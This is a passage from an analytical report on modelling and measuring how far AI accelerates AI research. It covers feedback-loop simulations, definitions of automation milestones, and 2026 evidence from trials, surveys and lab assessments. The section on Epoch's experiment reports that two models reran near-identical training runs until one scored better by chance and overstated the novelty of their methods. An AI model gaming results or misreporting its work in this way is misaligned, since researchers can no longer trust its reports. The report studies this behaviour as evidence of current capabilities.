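| 2027 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 59% | 4.4 | 58% |
| 2028 | 6.8 | 20 | 77% | 17 | 76% |
| 2029 | 18 | 83 | 89% | 59 | 87% |
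| 2030 | 35 | 300 | 94% | 180 | 93% |
| 2031 | 70 | 930 | 96.7% | 470 | 95.8% |
| 2032 | 140 | 2,600 | 98.2% | 1,100 | 97.5% |
| 2033 | 270 | 7,000 | Just under 99% | 2,500 | 98.5% |
| 2034 | 520 | 18,000 | 99.4% | 5,400 | 99.1% |

AI reaches 99% in late January 2033 with the feedback loop on and about nine months later, in mid-October, with it off. The first date is close to METR's median, which is a useful check on the arithmetic.

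By the start of 2033, the feedback has made software 2.8 times as efficient as it would otherwise be. Without the feedback, effective compute still grows about fourfold a year, so developers would make up that difference in about nine months.

The second run keeps the help that AI already gave in January 2026. Removing that help too makes research about 10% slower throughout and delays 99% automation by roughly another month.

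The next table repeats the calculation with one input at a time moved to the end of its range. Dates are in decimal years.

| Change from the middle values | Loop on | Loop off | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2033.1 | 2033.8 | 9 months |
| Labour's share of research 12% | 2033.2 | 2033.5 | 4 months |
| Labour's share of research 35% | 2033.0 | 2034.1 | 14 months |
| β = 0.3 | 2030.1 | 2030.8 | 8 months |
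| β = 1 | 2035.4 | 2036.1 | 8 months |
| 1/v = 1.5 | 2028.9 | 2029.4 | 5 months |
| 1/v = 4.2 | 2038.1 | 2039.0 | 11 months |

The inputs that most affect the date differ from those that most affect the feedback. Changing β moves the date by more than five years but barely changes the delay. Labour's share changes the delay substantially but hardly affects the date. Kwa noticed the small effect on the date and explained that labour and computing power both grow quickly, so it matters little which of them research depends on. That holds only because automation multiplies the work people can do on each remaining task. With the loop off, research progresses more slowly if it depends more on labour.

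### Why the loop saves months instead of years

In Davidson's best-guess run, removing AI's work delays full automation from 2044 to between 2050 and 2052. The delay in Kwa's model is much shorter, mainly because labour has a small exponent. As the automated share of tasks, f, rises from 37.5% to 99% over seven years, the work people do on each remaining task increases 62.5-fold. With labour's exponent of 0.21, that increase makes research only 2.4 times as fast. Over the same period, growth in computing power makes research about 47 times as fast, and hiring makes it 1.7 times as fast.

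The strength of the loop can also be written as a single number. At high levels of automation, 1−f shrinks in proportion to (C·S)^(−v), so automation multiplies research output by a factor proportional to

(C·S)^(α·v)

With the middle values, α·v is about 0.07, so a tenfold increase in effective compute raises research output by 19% through automation. But a tenfold increase in software efficiency makes further progress 10^0.65 ≈ 4.5 times as hard. Without growth in computing power or staff, software progress could accelerate only if α·v exceeded β. This never happens within Kwa's ranges, where α·v is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3.

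Effective compute starts out growing 13-fold a year in Kwa's model. Fast growth from other causes shortens the delay further, as it does with the inputs from the *Takeoff speeds update*.

The assumption about substitution also makes a large difference. Suppose extra AI work could partly make up for scarce human work, as in Davidson's best guess of rho = −0.5, and the supply of AI work were unlimited. The labour term would then contain 1/(1−f)^3 instead of 1/(1−f). With the other inputs unchanged, AI would reach 99% in about September 2031, and the feedback would save about two years instead of nine months. That saving is an upper limit for this value of rho, because the supply of AI work is always limited.

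Nine months is probably an underestimate of AI's total help for other reasons too. Kwa leaves out AI's effects on chip research and the wider economy, and doesn't model research taste as a separate skill. In the AI Futures Model, better taste lets researchers learn more from the same experiments, which eases the shortage of computing power that makes extra labour less useful. But the AI Futures Project expects the largest gains from taste to come after AI has taken over coding, so those gains would have less time to bring forward the automation of the remaining research.

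### What each date refers to

The choice of end point can move a forecast date by years, even within one model. In the middle run of Kwa's model with the loop on, AI can do 90% of research tasks in early 2029, 99% in January 2033 and 99.9% in 2037. A forecaster who counted 90% as near-complete automation would report a date almost four years earlier than one who required 99%.

The differences between models are larger. The AI Futures Project counts coding as automated when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. At that point, people could still choose the experiments, and the engineers could still be useful. Kwa's 99% covers all AI research but no other work. GATE's end point covers all labour, including physical work, because the model assumes AI can replace people in every task without robots or other new equipment.

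A forecaster could therefore consistently expect AI to automate coding in mid-2028, AI research in late 2032 and all work in 2034. None of these milestones is the same as Davidson's full automation. The closest equivalent in the AI Futures Model is a later milestone, AI that could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. The group describes its conversion from research ability to this more general ability as very rough.

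## How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

Kwa's model starts from an estimate that AI made research labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive in January 2026. Published figures range much more widely. In one trial, a group of programmers needed only 4% less time with AI, while some staff at the AI developer Anthropic say it makes them about twelve times as productive. The figures differ partly because people disagree about how useful AI is, and partly because they are often measuring different things.

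### Code, tasks, time and progress

Four quantities are easy to confuse:

- The share of code that AI writes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of internal data from June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May.
- The share of research tasks that AI can do, which is f in the Full Takeoff Model.
- The time that AI saves each worker, or how much more a worker gets done in the same time.
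- The speed-up of research as a whole, which is how much faster AI improves than it would without AI's help.

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest measure to collect and the least informative. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa points out that when other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only so far. If engineers spent half their time coding and AI then wrote all the code instantly, they could finish twice as many projects, which would take twice as much code. In that case, an eightfold increase would have to include a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

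Nobody has measured f directly. Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks in AI research and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. The ratings are judgements, and a forecaster can't average them into f without knowing how much each task matters.

### From a worker's productivity to the pace of research

As in the lower limit of the Full Takeoff Model, automating a share f of a researcher's tasks raises productivity by a factor of

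s = 1/(1−f), so f = 1 − 1/s

The gains of 1.33 and 2 times in METR's note on Kwa's model therefore correspond to f = 0.25 and f = 0.5.

Research as a whole speeds up less, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45. Under this formula, doubling labour without adding experiment compute makes software progress only 1.46 times as fast. Growth in effective compute speeds up even less, because it also depends on how many chips training runs use, and AI's help with research doesn't immediately increase that number. The last column of the table assumes that software normally provides half of the growth in effective compute.

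| Research tasks done by AI | Labour productivity | Software progress | Growth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 times | 1.17 times | 1.09 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.46 times | 1.23 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.3 times |

So AI could do half of all research tasks while overall progress sped up by less than a quarter. Diminishing returns would then shrink that gain over time unless f kept rising.

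### Trials and surveys

The best-known measurement of how much time AI saves is now mainly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, METR asked 16 experienced developers of major open-source projects to list tasks from their own work, 246 in all, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. METR found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them faster.

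METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, developers from the first trial took 18% less time (a speed-up of 1.22 times) and new participants took 4% less (1.04 times). Both confidence intervals include a slowdown. METR (2026) considers the result unreliable, because many developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true speed-up was probably larger.

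Survey estimates are higher. METR asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI had changed their work. By their median estimates, they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The difference makes sense if people use AI partly for work that wasn't worth doing before. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

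Participants in the 2025 trial got even the direction of the effect wrong, which is a good reason to distrust such answers. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

Records of finished work avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI looked at changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced developer would have needed to make each change without AI. On a small but growing fraction of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. If the estimates are right, no unaided person could have done that, but these are the most productive days, so they are weak evidence about the average.

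### What the laboratories report

In an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated from one of its indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

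Other companies have published less. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the amount of text its models generate per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6, but this measures how much researchers use AI rather than what they achieve with it. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists Google's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, though a model below those thresholds could still help researchers a good deal.

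The most detailed evidence about research as a whole comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main numbers:

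| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth of benchmark index since October 2025, relative to before | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 times |
| Range under other methods of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Result when other developers' models are included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% |

If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, its help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, or 1.3 times using the figure that includes other developers. METR calls the 80% estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

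Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. The index also covers tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump when Mythos appeared instead of a lasting acceleration. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Even so, the result surprised some well-informed people, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

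### How much faster the researchers would have to be

In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra works backwards from METR's result to the productivity of Anthropic's researchers:

1. Training compute isn't growing faster than before, so software has to supply all of the extra progress. For overall progress to double, software must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration.
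2. If labour and experiments are equally important, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then be 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. After several months, the necessary gain may be about tenfold.

Cotra stresses that the last figure is very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the square root were better established. With the middle exponent for labour in Kwa's model, 0.21, doubling or tripling software progress would take a 27- to 190-fold gain in labour productivity. At 0.35, the top of Kwa's range, it would take a 7- to 23-fold gain. So if METR is right about the acceleration and its cause, labour probably matters more than Kwa assumed, and the research feedback is stronger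 than in the middle run of Kwa's model, where it saves nine months.

Much of the extra progress could instead have come from more experiments. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But companies also use chips to test ideas. Tadepalli argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power. Counting that increase reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. Tadepalli infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives, so confirming it would require the company's actual figures for experiment compute.

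### Why effective compute can't show the loop by itself

Tadepalli's objection applies to any attempt to infer the strength of the loop from the growth of effective compute. With the formula labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45, each of the following combinations doubles the speed of software progress.

| Increase in effective labour | Increase in experiment compute | Speed of software progress |
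|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | None | 2 times |
| 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1.13 times | 4 times | 2 times |

Someone who sees only the resulting models can't tell these cases apart. AI's work explains the whole acceleration in the top row if the number of staff is constant, while almost all of the acceleration in the bottom row comes from buying chips. Hiring also adds to labour, and larger training runs increase effective compute even if software research makes no progress.

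Companies spend more partly because AI is useful, so the work AI does and the spending rise together. The Full Takeoff Model counts this spending as human investment, so a forecaster who attributed all of Anthropic's acceleration to AI's automation of research would count some of it twice.

To separate the two, researchers would need a company's monthly figures for staff and experiment compute, and a good estimate of what the staff could have done without AI. A company could get that estimate by restricting AI use on randomly chosen projects, as METR did with individual tasks. But such a trial would be hard to run because developers increasingly refuse to work without AI.

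### Whole research projects

Some evaluations test whether AI can do research from start to finish without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method for the later stages of training. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO, a recent method from a human-written paper that neither model had seen.

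GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, or 35% on a generous reading. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated how novel their methods were. Researchers would have had to check everything, which reduces the time saved. Two newer models also failed to fully match SDPO's results, even though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training.

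The comparison is demanding because SDPO worked, and most human researchers given the same resources might also fail to invent something as good. The experiment also covers only one method, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. It had six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus GPU time. Most of the team had expected it to get stuck on technical errors, but it did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. Researchers who had written the original papers gave its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

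Most of the failures were errors of judgement. The AI proposed sensible hypotheses, then dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. When automated reviewers criticised the design, it added caveats instead of changing direction, and it stopped with more than half of its budget unspent. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, but the results were poor enough that this probably made little difference.

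METR found the same weakness with newer tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The length of tasks that AI can complete was still growing exponentially. But when models designed evaluations for METR, its staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

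AI does much better when someone else has chosen the goal and a computer can score the result. In Anthropic's standard test of speeding up a small training program, Claude's speed-up rose from threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. In another project, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between a weakly supervised model and a fully trained one, while two human researchers closed 23%. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

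Anthropic's evidence on AI's research judgement is mixed. In its headline result, Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher in 64% of 129 cases, but Anthropic picked moments when the researcher was about to take a detour. In 127 cases where the researcher's next step was already good, models suggested a better one only about 20% of the time.

How much these failures slow AI progress depends on how much of that progress requires open-ended research. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and that major new ideas are years apart. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two members of the Kirgis team, reply in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that even a hundredfold speed-up of some parts of research would do little if the other parts remained slow. Anthropic itself has run into a version of this problem, since people can't review code as fast as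 Claude writes it.

### 2026 on the model's scale

A productivity gain can be converted into a share of tasks automated, but the result depends on how well extra AI work can substitute for scarce human work. The next table uses both limits from the Full Takeoff Model, with the substitution parameter set to −0.5. The conversion is original to this report and treats each gain as if it applied to all research labour.

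| Evidence | Gain in productivity | Share of tasks if AI only matches people's work | Share of tasks with unlimited AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR follow-up trial, new participants | 1.04 times | 4% | 1% |
| METR follow-up trial, returning participants | 1.22 times | 18% | 6% |
| METR survey, value of work | 1.4–2 times | 29–50% | 11–21% |
| Anthropic staff poll, March 2026 | 4 times | 75% | 37% |
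| Cotra's inference from METR's assessment | About 10 times | 90% | 54% |

The trial covers ordinary software development with tools from late 2025 and early 2026, so it is weak evidence about a leading laboratory at the end of 2026. Even if Anthropic's staff overestimated their gain by a factor of two, AI would be doing 21% to 50% of their research tasks. METR's results point to a similar share. They imply a speed-up from AI of 1.3 to 1.7 times, close to Davidson's guesses of 1.3 times at 20% automation and 1.8 times at 40%.

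Anthropic has therefore probably passed 20%, where AI and people contribute equally to the growth of software research in the model, and may have passed 25%, where AI overtakes human investment. But Davidson calculated these thresholds with 2023 growth rates. They rise to about 26% and 35% with the faster growth of people and computing power in Crox's update, so AI may not yet have overtaken human investment. Passing 20% by the end of 2026 also agrees with Crox's central scenario.

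The 6% mark for wake-up refers to all cognitive tasks in the economy, where the evidence is weaker. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best models met 65% of the requirements on a set of Epoch AI's real work tasks. This doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the tasks, because an employer may have no use for a report that is two-thirds right. Davidson guesses that AI will be able to do 20% to 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the economy. If AI now does between a fifth and half of the research at a leading laboratory, it can probably do more than 6% of tasks in the economy, but the share could be above or below 20%. Investors have behaved much as they do after wake-up in the model. In Crox's update, the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run grows 2.5-fold a year, not far below the threefold growth Davidson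 assumed.

METR's assessment, the staff reports and AI's results on tasks with a clear score suggest that the loop is strong early on. The failed research projects, METR's tests of judgement and Google's statement that its model hasn't reached the company's thresholds suggest that the loop is weaker and becomes strong only late. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an AI system that fails at whole projects can still do half of the tasks within them, which helps a researcher who supplies the judgement. The failures are therefore strong evidence that f is well below 100%, but only weak evidence that it is small.

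Together, the findings suggest a wide effective FLOP gap, with engineering automated early and research judgement much later, which would give the feedback more time to act. But if f stopped rising because judgement proved hard to automate, diminishing returns would gradually eliminate Anthropic's current speed-up. If progress stayed twice as fast through 2027 without a matching rise in staff and experiment compute, that would be much better evidence of a strong feedback loop than one year of acceleration.
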